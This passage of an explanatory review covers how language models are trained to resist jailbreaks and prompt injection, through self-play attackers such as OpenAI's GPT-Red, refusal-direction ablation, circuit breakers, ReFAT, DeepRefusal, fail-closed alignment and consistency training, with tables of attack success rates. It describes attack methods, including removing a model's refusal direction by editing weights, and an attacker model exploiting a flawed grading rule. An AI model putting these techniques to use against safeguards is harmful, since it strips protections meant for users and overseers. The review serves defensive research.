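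These attacks are static, and WildJailbreak also supplied the plain requests used in training. Liu and colleagues compared the self-play model with the original against attacks that adapt. After self-play, PAIR's success rate fell from 21.8% to 10.8% and AutoDAN's from 17.0% to 10.5%. X-Teaming, in which language models plan an attack over several turns, still succeeded 66% of the time, down from 76%. On two smaller Qwen models, it succeeded 62% and 80% of the time after self-play. Each round of the game is a single exchange, so the defender never trained on multi-turn conversations.

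The attacker also needs a defender that learns. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a frozen defender, 86.3% of its attacks relied on one tactic, whereas no tactic accounted for more than 30% in self-play. The private reasoning also helped, at least for Llama-3.1-8B. With it, the trained model complied with 93.6% of harmless prompts written to resemble jailbreaks, compared with 52.8% without it.

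### An attacker inside preference training

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Preference Learning for Robust LLM Alignment*, apply the idea to DPO. They start from ordinary preference data, in which each prompt has a better reply $y^s$ and a worse reply $y^h$. The attacker writes eight variants of the prompt, and each variant $x'$ gets the score

$$R(x') = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^h\mid x')}{\pi_\theta(y^s\mid x')} - \alpha\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^h\mid x')}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^s\mid x')}.$$

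The first term is high if the variant makes the defender favour the worse reply. The second term subtracts a fraction $\alpha$ of the same preference in the reference model, so the score is higher for weaknesses specific to the defender. Setting $\alpha = 0.2$ gave the best results. DPO then trains the attacker on a pair made up of the highest- and lowest-scoring variants. DPO also trains the defender on the original two replies, with the highest-scoring variant as the prompt.

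This method needs no outside judge because the score comes from the models' own probabilities. But the score uses only two stored replies, and it has no term for whether a variant is still the same request as the original prompt.

Wang and colleagues tested whether training the attacker helps by running the method with a fixed attacker. The table shows attack success rates on Mistral-7B and, in the last column, the share of harmless XSTest questions the model refused.

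| Training | Plain requests | Rewritten requests | Rewritten using examples | GCG | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 56.25% | 46.25% | 43.75% | 67.50% | 20.00% |
| DPO | 32.50% | 33.00% | 33.75% | 58.75% | 29.33% |
| Fixed attacker | 31.25% | 30.50% | 37.50% | 55.00% | 31.56% |
| Trained attacker | 11.25% | 16.00% | 23.75% | 41.25% | 40.89% |

Adding a trained attacker to DPO made the model much more robust, while a fixed attacker helped little. However, the model trained with the trained attacker also refused twice as many harmless questions as the original model. The success rate of undisguised requests fell about as much as that of rewritten ones, so some of the gain probably comes from a general readiness to refuse. Unlike Self-RedTeam, this method does not reward the attacker for provoking needless refusals. On Llama-3-8B, which was more robust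 to begin with, using the trained attacker instead of the fixed one mainly improved resistance to requests rewritten using examples (6.25% attack success, compared with 13.75%) and did not improve resistance to GCG.

### GPT-Red and the instruction hierarchy

OpenAI has used self-play on a far larger scale, mostly against prompt injection. It built GPT-Red from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, and used about as much computing power on it as on the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. Wallace and colleagues describe this as the largest safety training run on record.

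OpenAI's IH-Challenge environments turn the instruction hierarchy into a game between an attacking model and a defending model. OpenAI's version of the hierarchy ranks system messages above even the application developer's. Each environment contains a conversation with an instruction in a high-priority message and an empty slot in a lower-priority one. For example, the system message might contain a PIN and forbid the defender to reveal it. The attacker fills the slot, and a program checks whether the PIN appears in the defender's reply.

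A grading program makes fewer errors of judgment than a language model, but an attacker can exploit a badly written rule. In one case, the system message banned Unicode symbols and the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, which the program counted as a violation. OpenAI later changed the grading to remove such ambiguities, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

For indirect injections, OpenAI adapted its ordinary training tasks, which include web research, email, function calls and coding. The attacker may change one tool result or a few unprotected files. Wallace and colleagues describe a training round that works as follows:

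1. The system selects a task, a defender and a place where an outsider could plausibly plant text. It gives the attacker a goal, such as getting the defender to leak a simulated password.
2. The attacker drafts an injection, tries it on the defender, studies the result and revises it. These trial runs earn nothing.
3. Programs and language-model judges check that the final attack respects the limits on what an outsider could change. An invalid attack scores zero.
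4. The defender resumes its task with the attack in place.
5. The attacker earns a reward if it achieved its goal. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing the task.
6. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The defender cannot win by refusing everything, because its reward also depends on the task. The attacker's and defender's rewards are usually not exact opposites, so both can fail in the same round.

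The second step makes GPT-Red adaptive. In a test with a frozen attacker, revising one attack over several queries worked better than spending the same number of queries on independent attempts. OpenAI reported in its announcement that the finished GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios from a public injection competition, compared with 13% for human testers. Wallace and colleagues note that humans may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would miss.

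### Many defenders and a learning attacker

In early runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on one narrow class of attacks. OpenAI therefore trained the attacker against many defenders, including some robust to different attacks, so it had to look for the weaknesses of each. In one run with nine frozen defenders, attacks that worked on one did not always work on the other eight.

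To isolate the effect of training the attacker, Wallace and colleagues used the IH-Challenge environments to train a smaller GPT-5 model against three attackers: a frozen model, a frozen model that could test and revise its attacks, and a model that learned through self-play. The defender improved fastest, and ended up most robust to held-out direct injections, when the attacker learned too. During self-play, the attacker's success rate rose as it found new strategies and fell as the defender learned to resist them. Later versions of the attacker also did better against almost all versions of the defender, including earlier ones. When the defender did not learn, the attacker got better at beating that defender but worse against others, as Liu and colleagues' work would suggest.

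Together with the results for the smaller open models, this is good evidence that training against an attacker that keeps learning produces a more robust defender than training against a frozen attacker. However, OpenAI's experiment covers only direct injections.

### How GPT-5.6 performed

During self-play, GPT-Red trained against earlier models, up to GPT-5.5. OpenAI then used it to generate injections for GPT-5.6's reinforcement learning. The production model therefore learned from the attacks of a fully trained attacker, not one that was learning alongside it. Earlier versions of GPT-Red had already helped train GPT-5.6's predecessors, starting with GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.3 (OpenAI's two accounts differ).

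The results differed between stored and fresh attacks. In the fresh tests, GPT-Red could query GPT-5.6 and adapt its attacks to that model.

| Test | Attacks | Share resisted by GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Human injections from the competition | Stored | 100% |
| Strong attacks, new datasets and a new domain | Stored | From just over 50% to 89% |
| Direct injections that imitate the model's own reasoning | Stored | 95.9% |
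| Indirect injections in the competition's scenarios | Fresh | Over 96% |
| Direct injections | Fresh | 99.95% |

The perfect score is the least informative because people wrote those injections for older models, and nobody revised them after seeing how GPT-5.6 responded. The score also counts one apparently successful injection as a grading error.

The second row comes from a much harder set of attacks. OpenAI ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked on a defender, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. It also excluded one dataset from each domain, and all agentic coding tasks, from training. GPT-5.6 still resisted most of the attacks, which suggests that it learned more than its training examples. But in the hardest category, nearly half the attacks succeeded. Scores on the fresh tests were higher partly because their average includes GPT-Red's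 failed attempts, while the strong stored attacks were selected because they had already worked.

Some attacks insert text that imitates the model's reasoning, which the model can treat as its own earlier conclusions. GPT-5.1 resisted only 5.2% of these attacks. It was trained to follow the instruction hierarchy without attacks from a model like GPT-Red, but it also differs from GPT-5.6 in many other ways, so the whole gap between them can't confidently be credited to self-play.

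TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives average per-attempt success rates for indirect injections of 3.77% against Sol, the flagship GPT-5.6 model, and 3.32% and 2.94% against the cheaper Terra and Luna. If each attempt had an independent 3.77% chance of success, an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed at least once about 44% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, since successful attacks cluster in the easier scenarios.

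A larger problem is that OpenAI tested its own model with the attacker that had supplied the model's training data, so GPT-5.6 may have become good at recognising GPT-Red's style in particular. OpenAI's older set of injections in search results and function calls provides a partial check. OpenAI reports that Sol resisted 91.0% of these, compared with 69.7% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. The company also says that the training did not make GPT-5.6 less capable or more prone to refuse. TechRepublic says that only independent tests can show how far the results carry over to other applications.

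### Jailbreaks, newer models and outside tests

The evidence on jailbreaks is much thinner. GPT-Red did train on them, with a reward based on how close the defender came to the most harmful possible answer, but it trained less on jailbreaks, multi-turn attacks and images than on text injections. Sol resisted multi-turn jailbreaks about as well as GPT-5.5 Thinking did, and OpenAI called these results "directional rather than definitive". OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), the card for a revised version of the model, also describes resistance comparable to that of earlier models. According to the security vendor Penligent, the UK AI Security Institute found jailbreaks that worked across many cybersecurity requests in every round of testing up to GPT-5.6's launch. Resistance to jailbreaks therefore did not improve nearly as much as resistance to injections.

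In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was better than earlier models at resisting multi-turn attackers that adjusted to its answers, even though OpenAI had not used those attackers in training. Half the prompts in its static jailbreak tests also came from an attacker kept out of training. These results are better evidence of generalisation than those for GPT-5.6, but OpenAI credits "new robustness safety training techniques" without separating the effect of self-play.

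Both the developer and an outside security company, Gray Swan, tested Astra against injections. In the developer's test, which used GPT-Red's indirect attacks, the failure rate fell from 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.21% for Astra, an eighteenfold improvement. Gray Swan used 1,810 attacks from its own public competitions and estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts per scenario would succeed 27.0% of the time against Sol and 8.5% against Astra, about a threefold improvement. The two tests count success differently, so the ratios are not strictly comparable. Still, we would expect a larger improvement in the developer's test if Astra had partly adapted to GPT-Red's typical attacks. Gray Swan also used stored attacks, so an attacker who studied Astra might succeed more often.

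Progress has been less even among OpenAI's cheaper models. In *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, a Chinese news report on the October 2026 releases, 鲍 gives indirect-injection scores of 97.13% for GPT-6 Sol and 95.80% for GPT-6 Luna. If the tests are comparable, Sol scored less than one percentage point higher than its GPT-5.6 version, and Luna scored slightly lower than its own. Both models resisted multi-turn jailbreaks better than GPT-5.6 Sol, however many attempts the attacker had.

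Anthropic's models have also become more resistant to prompt injection. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate yet on a Gray Swan injection benchmark. Digital Applied (2026) cites figures showing that adaptive injections in coding tasks succeeded 0.41% of the time against Claude Fable 5, released alongside Mythos 5, compared with 2.09% against Opus 4.8. Wallace and colleagues cite Anthropic as an example of a developer that uses reinforcement learning on attacks from sources such as human testers and prompted models. Strong results on injections may therefore be possible without an attacker trained at GPT-Red's scale.

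Low injection success rates in coding do not carry over to every setting. No injections succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 in a constrained coding environment, according to figures VentureBeat took from Anthropic's February 2026 card for the model. When the model used a computer through a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. With the safeguards on, the figure for 200 attempts was still 57.1%.

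## The view that refusal should be built into internal activations

Self-play keeps producing new attacks, but the defender learns only from prompts that its attacker finds, and no search covers every wording of a harmful request. Harmful replies vary less. Two very different prompts can lead a model to write the same dangerous instructions, and the model may pass through similar internal states while it writes them. If it does, developers can train on those states directly, whatever prompt led to them.

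Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* for disrupting the internal activations that lead to harmful replies. Developers then need examples of replies the model should never give, which are easier to list than the prompts that might elicit them. The model also writes a reply in many steps, and the method can interrupt it at each one. Other researchers instead look for the internal signal that makes a model refuse, then train the model to refuse even when that signal is missing.

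### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for this signal in 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. They gave each model 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded its activations just after the instruction, where it is about to start its reply. Let $h(x)$ be the activation for prompt $x$ at one layer and one token. The difference in means is

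$$r = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{D}_{\text{harmful}}} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{D}_{\text{harmless}}} h(x).$$

Every combination of layer and token gives a candidate for $r$. The team tested the candidates on further prompts and kept the one that best controlled refusal when they added it to the activations or removed it. With $\hat r = r/\|r\|$, which has length 1, the two operations are

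$$\text{add: } h' = h + r, \qquad \text{remove: } h' = h - (\hat r^{\top} h)\,\hat r.$$

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose that the average activation is $(5, 5)$ for harmful instructions and $(2, 1)$ for harmless ones. Then $r = (3, 4)$, its length is 5, and $\hat r = (0.6, 0.8)$. The component of an activation along $\hat r$ is 7 for the average harmful instruction ($0.6\times5 + 0.8\times5$) and 2 for the average harmless one. Now take a harmful request with activation $(4, 7)$. Its component is $2.4 + 5.6 = 8$, and removing it gives

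$$(4, 7) - 8\,(0.6, 0.8) = (-0.8,\, 0.6).$$

The activation's new component along $\hat r$ is zero, and its components at right angles to $\hat r$ stay the same. Adding $r$ to the average harmless activation, $(2, 1)$, gives the average harmful activation, $(5, 5)$.

Removing the direction at every layer and token made all 13 models much less likely to refuse harmful instructions, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. When asked about the physical benefits of yoga, one Gemma model refused on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

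Anyone who can download a model can permanently remove its refusal by editing its weights. The edit succeeded on 79.2% of HarmBench behaviours against a Qwen model with 7 billion weights, about as often as GCG, which needs a separate search for every request. Against Llama-2-7B, it succeeded on 22.6% with the standard system prompt and 79.9% without it. The edited models did about as well as before on most tests of knowledge and reasoning, so ordinary safety training had left refusal easy to separate from the models' other abilities.

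Adversarial prompts seem to exploit the same weakness from outside the model. Arditi and colleagues found a GCG-style suffix that lowered the refusal component of harmful requests to about the level of harmless ones, while random suffixes of the same length left it high. The suffix also shifted attention in the most relevant parts of the model from the request to itself. This was one suffix on one small model, but Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, found that GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and human-written jailbreaks all shifted activations away from refusal in three larger models, far more consistently than chance would explain. When they reset the refusal component to its usual value for undisguised harmful requests (7 in the example), the attacks almost entirely stopped working, which is good evidence that suppressing this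 component is part of how the attacks succeed.

Describing refusal as a single direction is a simplification. Arditi and colleagues warn that their direction might represent harm or danger more than refusal. *Minionese* (2026) describes later research that found families of directions that can control refusal, and other work that separated a direction for harmfulness from one for refusal. In that other work, a model's activations could still mark a request as harmful after a jailbreak had suppressed the refusal. This supports the case for training on activations because it suggests that many jailbreaks leave intact the information a model needs to refuse.

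### Circuit breakers

Circuit breakers leave the refusal direction alone and disrupt the states that produce harmful text. Training compares the model with a frozen copy of the original. Let $h_0$ and $h_\theta$ be the activations of the frozen copy and the trained model at selected layers. On harmful text $x_s$, training minimises the rerouting loss

$$\mathcal{L}_s = \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{h_0(x_s)\cdot h_\theta(x_s)}{\|h_0(x_s)\|\,\|h_\theta(x_s)\|}\right).$$

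The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two activations. It is 1 at the start, when the two models are identical, and 0 once they are at right angles, where the loss stops pushing. Later layers then no longer receive the pattern from which the original model would have continued the harmful reply. On ordinary text $x_r$, a retain loss keeps the activations where they were:

$$\mathcal{L}_r = \|h_0(x_r) - h_\theta(x_r)\|.$$

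Training minimises a weighted sum of the two losses. At first all the weight is on rerouting, and by the last step it is split equally.

A well-trained model seldom produces the harmful replies that the method works on. Zou and colleagues therefore included harmful replies in the training data without the requests that would trigger a refusal. For Llama-3-8B, they also added refusals to the ordinary text, so that the model would keep refusing in the usual way and the circuit breaker would act only if refusal failed. When the circuit breaker acts, the model often produces gibberish.

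The average success rate across plain requests and nine attacks fell from 38.1% to 3.8% against Llama-3-8B, and from 76.7% to 9.8% against a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. Against Llama-3-8B, GCG's success rate fell from 44.5% to 2.5%, prefilling's from 84.9% to 3.3%, and PAIR's from 18.7% to 7.5%. Scores for ordinary conversation hardly changed. The training used none of these attacks, which supports the argument that developers can protect a model without knowing how it will be attacked.

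But developers still have to anticipate which kinds of harm to train against. When the team trained separate models on six categories of harmful text, each model was most robust on its own category. Training on a broad category, such as illegal activities, generalized to the other categories better than training on a narrow one, such as cybercrime.

Later tests have weakened the original claims. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn and Geisler, 2024) used a stronger search to raise the success rate of embedding attacks on the two released models from 9.6% and 15.7% to 100%, though the stronger attack also broke every other model tested. The original study covered only single-turn conversations. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) reports that 54.2% of automated multi-turn attacks on the Llama-3-8B version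 were judged successful, only slightly fewer than on the original model, though the exact figure is uncertain because the judge made errors. The comparison with DAT showed that natural-sounding prompts also defeat circuit breakers on most behaviours. Circuit breakers still look strong against prefilling and GCG, but they do not make a model robust to unforeseen attacks in general.

### Training a model to refuse without its refusal direction

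Yu and colleagues turned the removal of the refusal direction into a training method, ReFAT. If attacks work by suppressing that direction, developers can imitate them all by removing it during training, with no search for prompts. Let $\pi_\theta^{-r}$ be the model with the direction removed at every layer. ReFAT minimises

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}\big[p\log\pi_\theta^{-r}(y^s\mid x) + (1-p)\log\pi_\theta(y^s\mid x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{harmless}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big],$$

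where $y^s$ is a refusal and $p$ is the probability of removing the direction for a harmful request. The model must learn to refuse from whatever other information it has. The direction moves as the weights change, so ReFAT recalculates it every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. Nothing is removed when the finished model is in use.

The team argues that removing the direction comes close to the worst change an attacker could make to the activations. In a comparison with 99 random changes, removing directions taken from the last few layers did nearly the most damage. This is weak evidence, because almost all random changes to thousands of numbers are useless as attacks. The results on real prompts are more convincing. On Mistral-7B, ReFAT cut PAIR's success rate from 69.7% to 21.8%, while continuous adversarial training (CAT) cut it to 45.7%. On Llama-3-8B, ReFAT cut it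 from 29.9% to 11.5%. GCG still succeeded 13.3% of the time against ReFAT on that model, slightly more often than against CAT (11.8%) or latent adversarial training (LAT, 9.1%), but ReFAT needed about a tenth of the computing. Some of the successful GCG prompts made the model answer in Italian or slang, unlike the text the team had used to calculate the direction.

DeepRefusal, from Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, removes the direction at random. It calculates $\hat r$ once, before training, and changes the activation at layer $l$ and token $t$ to

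$$h' = h - Q_l M_{l,t}\,(\hat r^{\top}h)\,\hat r,$$

where $Q_l$ and $M_{l,t}$ are each 1 with probability 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The direction therefore disappears at about a quarter of positions, in a different pattern each time, and the model has to be able to restore its refusal from many starting points. Some training examples also begin with 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful reply, after which the model must break off and refuse.

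The table gives attack success rates on Llama-3-8B. CodeAttack hides a request inside a programming task. The last two columns give the rates when a white-box attacker removes the refusal direction, calculated from either the trained model or the original one.

| Training | CodeAttack | GCG | Prefilling | Trained model's direction removed | Original direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 87.1% | 24.0% | 86.8% | 92.5% | 92.5% |
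| Refusal training | 58.8% | 62.0% | 82.7% | 83.5% | 70.8% |
| Refusal training with harmful openings | 46.7% | 50.0% | 3.0% | 77.7% | 76.6% |
| Circuit breakers | 45.7% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 48.0% |
| LAT | 49.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 91.0% | 87.5% |
| DeepRefusal | 0.2% | 2.0% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.4% |

A model trained with latent adversarial training (LAT) resisted nearly all GCG and prefilling attacks, but removing one direction from its activations disabled its refusals. A model can therefore resist adversarial prompts even if its ability to refuse depends on one direction.

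DeepRefusal's low scores in the last three columns are partly unsurprising, since the model had trained on harmful openings and on removal of the refusal direction. Each part of the training protects against the corresponding attack. Without the harmful openings, prefilling succeeded 83.7% of the time and GCG 50%. CodeAttack is a better test of generalisation. It almost never worked on the Llama and Gemma models but succeeded 73.5% of the time on Mistral-7B. Removing the trained model's refusal direction still worked 36.9% of the time on Llama-2-7B. Removing the direction more often during training helped against some attacks but also made the model refuse more harmless requests.

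Xie and colleagues also report that circuit breakers cut Llama-3-8B's score on a mathematics test from 75.4% to 42.8%. The lower figure is probably a copying error. Their scores for the circuit-breaker version of Llama-3-8B on that test and on a general knowledge test match those for Mistral-7B to the second decimal place, and Zou and colleagues found almost no loss on a set of tests that included the same mathematics questions.

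### Fail-closed alignment

ReFAT and DeepRefusal each remove one direction at a time, so a model could pass their training by moving its refusal to another single direction. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, argue that this does not fix the basic flaw. In engineering, a system fails open if a partial failure lets everything through, and fails closed if it blocks instead. Chat models fail open because removing one direction disables refusal even though others exist. Coalson and Hong propose giving the model several ways to refuse, each of which works without the rest.

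Their method has ten rounds, and round $k$ works as follows:

1. Find a direction $r_k$ that controls refusal in the current model. The search starts from the difference in means and uses gradients to improve it. The new direction must not be a combination of earlier ones.
2. Build an operation that removes $r_1, \ldots, r_k$ together.
3. Retrain the model to refuse harmful requests with all of these directions removed, at every layer and token.

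Removing several directions takes some care when they are not at right angles. Suppose that $r_1 = (1, 0, 0)$, $r_2 = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$ and the activation is $(3, 4, 2)$. Removing $r_1$ gives $(0, 4, 2)$. Removing $r_2$ from that gives $(-1.92, 1.44, 2)$, which has a component along $r_1$ again. Coalson and Hong avoid this by finding perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the same space, and placing them in the columns of a matrix $Q_k$. The operation is then

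$$h' = h - Q_kQ_k^{\top}h.$$

In the example, $Q_2$ contains $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$, and the result is $(0, 0, 2)$, with nothing left along either original direction.

Write $\pi_\theta^{-Q_k}$ for the model under this operation. Each round minimises

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}\Big[\sum_t\log\pi_\theta^{-Q_k}(y^s_t\mid x, y^s_{<t})\Big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmless}}\Big[\sum_t\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\Big].$$

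The first term teaches the model to refuse with the known directions removed. The second keeps the model close to the original, $\pi_{\theta_0}$, on harmless requests, with no directions removed. The researchers set $\lambda = 1$. For most models, they used training replies from the original model, which worked better than replies from other models. They then compared the models from each round and kept the one that best resisted a small set of attacks on separate prompts.

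They compared the method with four others on five models, using six attacks: GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR, persuasive rewriting (PAP), human-written templates and FlipAttack, which disguises a request by reordering its text. Augmented refusal training is SFT on responses that begin harmfully and then refuse. The table gives the average success rate over the six attacks.

| Model | Original | Augmented refusal training | CAT | LAT | DeepRefusal | Fail-closed |
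|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 14.2% | 2.2% | 8.8% | 1.3% | 1.9% | 1.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 10.9% | 2.2% | 3.0% | 2.0% | 1.8% | 0.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 40.9% | 2.6% | 3.4% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 1.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 47.5% | 39.6% | 6.6% | 3.2% | 7.4% | 4.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 28.5% | 9.0% | 1.0% | 0.6% | 2.7% | 1.1% |
| All five | 28.4% | 11.1% | 4.5% | 2.1% | 3.3% | 1.6% |

Fail-closed alignment has the lowest overall average, but its lead over LAT is only 0.44 percentage points and is not statistically significant ($p = 0.051$). LAT did better on two of the five models. Fail-closed alignment's leads over the other three methods are significant. These significance tests account for chance in the choice of prompts, but not for how much the results would vary if the team retrained the models. The fail-closed models also complied with more harmless requests, on average, than those trained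 with any of the other four methods.

Much of the gap between fail-closed alignment and augmented refusal training comes from Gemma-2-9B, where augmented training barely worked. FlipAttack succeeded against it 82% of the time, with or without the training. Coalson and Hong found that the attack suppressed the refusal direction by 96.4%. When they restored the direction, FlipAttack never succeeded, while adding a random direction of the same size made almost no difference. The model clearly still depended on one direction after further safety training.

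Three of the six attacks (GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR) were adaptive in the sense that they searched for prompts against each trained model. The method's strongest result was against PAIR, which succeeded at most 4% of the time on any fail-closed model. Every other method had at least one model on which PAIR succeeded 17.5% of the time or more. The other three attacks did not adjust to the model, but one of them, FlipAttack, succeeded 21.5% of the time on the fail-closed version of Gemma-2-9B and never on the LAT or DeepRefusal versions. The study did not include an attack designed around the defence, such as a search for prompts that suppress many refusal directions at once.

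### Whether the extra directions work

To test whether Llama-3-8B had learned several ways to refuse, the team removed the ten directions found during training, one after another, until all were gone. The attack success rate rose only from 0% to 1%. In the same test, the rate rose to 97% for a version whose training had removed only the newest direction in each round. That version had also learned several directions that could trigger refusal, but it could not refuse without them. On Gemma-2-2B, prompt attacks succeeded about five times as often against a model trained this second way as against the fail-closed one.

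The 1% result somewhat overstates the model's robustness, because the model was trained to refuse with those same directions removed. A harder test is to find a new direction in the finished model and remove that. In Llama-3-8B, removing a direction found by difference in means had no effect on refusals, but removing one found by gradient search let attacks succeed 17% of the time. That is far below the original model's 93%, but it shows that some of the finished model's refusals still depend on a single direction.

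There are also probably fewer than ten independent ways to refuse. Adding a direction to harmless requests brought compliance below 80% for five of the ten directions, and below 10% for three. The first five directions were clearly active on harmful requests, while the last five were almost inactive. Coalson and Hong suspect that the later rounds taught the model to refuse in ways that a single direction can't capture.

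Jailbreaks still weakened all five active directions. GCG reduced each by 10% to 15%, while AutoDAN and PAIR reduced the first two by more than half and the other three by 25% to 45%. Every attack left some of the signal in place, which is consistent with redundancy protecting the model. But because the attacks weakened all five directions at once, the evidence does not rule out a stronger attack that suppresses them together.

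The protection was incomplete in other tests. Prefilling succeeded at least 83.5% of the time on the fail-closed version of Llama-3-8B, but at most 5.5% on the two Gemma models and Qwen2.5-14B. Best-of-N, with 7,200 attempts per request, succeeded on 14% of requests against the fail-closed version of Llama-2-7B, down from 98% against the original. Against the fail-closed version of Gemma-2-2B, it succeeded on 12%, slightly more than against the DeepRefusal (8%) or LAT (10%) versions. On the newer Granite-4.1-8B, the average success rate of the six main attacks fell from 46.0% to 1.9% with the fail-closed version. DeepRefusal lowered it to 0.7% but refused many more harmless requests.

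Coalson and Hong did not test multi-turn attacks, reasoning models or any model above 14 billion parameters. They expect that reasoning models may refuse through different internal mechanisms, so the method may not transfer to them directly. They also left ReFAT out of the comparison because they could not reliably reproduce its published results.

### Steering activations at run time

A developer can also change a model's activations while it is in use, without training it. The simplest way is to add a refusal direction, but this makes the model refuse harmless requests too. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that 11 types of refusal, including refusals for safety and refusals of unclear requests, have distinct directions, but that steering along any of them gave much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones.

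Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERM*, avoid a fixed direction. Their method monitors how widely the model spreads its attention over earlier tokens, compared with how widely it did so while reading the prompt. If attention stays unusually diffuse during the reply, a control signal $C_t$ between 0 and 1 rises. At one chosen layer, the method then rescales the change that the layer makes to recent tokens:

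$$h'_{\text{out}} = h_{\text{in}} + \omega_t\,(h_{\text{out}} - h_{\text{in}}), \qquad \omega_t = \max(-1,\; 1 - \beta C_t),$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength. If $\beta C_t = 0.4$, the layer makes 60% of its usual change. If $\beta C_t = 1.5$, it makes half of its usual change in the opposite direction.

Across seven kinds of jailbreak, TERM raised the average share of attacks resisted from 38.1% to 97.0% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 30.3% to 89.3% on Gemma-2-9B, outperforming seven other run-time defences. The benefit varied widely within the Qwen3 family, with a gain of 42 percentage points on the 1.7B model and under 2 points on the 8B model. Dang and colleagues leave adaptive and multi-turn attacks to future work. They also did not compare TERM with methods that train the model, so its scores cannot be compared with those of fail-closed alignment.

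TERM is easy to add to an existing model and slows it by only about 6%. It leaves the weights unchanged, so anyone who downloads the model can run it without TERM. A company that keeps its weights private could in principle add TERM to a model trained to refuse.

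## Training a model to treat a disguised request like a plain one

Many jailbreaks work on models that would refuse the same request in plain words. Consistency training teaches a model to behave as it already does on the plain request when that request is reworded or surrounded by other text. Developers need pairs of plain and disguised prompts, but they don't have to write any refusals or train a reward model.

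The method comes from work on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with whatever the user seems to believe. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) gives a harmless pair of prompts as an example. In the plain prompt, the user asks what 2 + 2 is and offers the choices 4 and 5. In the wrapped prompt, the user adds that a mathematics expert usually picks 5. The added sentence should not change the model's answer, just as a fictional frame should not change how it responds to a request for bomb-making instructions.

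### Matching words or matching activations

Let $x$ be the plain prompt, $\tilde{x}$ the wrapped one and $\pi_{\theta_0}$ the model before training. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which Chua and colleagues introduced in 2024, samples a reply $y$ from $\pi_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x)$ and minimises the cross-entropy

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid\tilde{x},y_{<t})\Big].$$

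This method uses supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train the model to give a disguised request the same reply it gave the plain one. If the model answers "4" to a plain question, it learns to answer "4" to the disguised version.

Irpan and colleagues' own method, activation consistency training (ACT), ignores the reply and compares activations while the model reads the prompt. Let $h_\theta^{l,t}(x)$ be the activation at layer $l$ and token $t$, and let $S$ be the longest run of identical tokens at the end of the two prompts. ACT minimises

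$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ACT}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{l,\;t\in S}\Big[\big\|h_\theta^{l,t}(\tilde{x}) - h_{\theta_0}^{l,t}(x)\big\|^2\Big],$$

where the activations for the plain prompt come from a frozen copy of the model. Suppose that at one shared token the activation is $(5, 5)$ for a plain harmful request and $(2, 1)$ for a jailbreak of it. The squared distance is $3^2 + 4^2 = 25$, and training pulls the jailbreak's activation towards $(5, 5)$. If the jailbreak works by suppressing the refusal direction, this restores it.

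In the arithmetic pair, $S$ covers the whole question. When a jailbreak completely rewords the request, the two prompts share only the formatting tokens that end the user's message and open the reply. Shah and colleagues put the number of these tokens at about six.

Before training anything, Irpan and colleagues tested the idea by copying activations from the plain prompt into the model as it read the wrapped one. A small Gemma 2 model then avoided sycophancy 86% of the time, compared with 49% without copying and 65% when they copied only one layer. This is why ACT acts on every layer.

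### Results on Gemma and Gemini

For jailbreaks, the team built training pairs from HarmBench and kept those where the model refused the plain request but complied with the disguised one, which left 830 to 1,330 pairs per model. They also used such pairs for DPO, preferring the reply to the plain request over the reply to the jailbreak. The table gives attack success rates on ClearHarm, a set of clearly harmful requests, under a mix of familiar and new jailbreaks.

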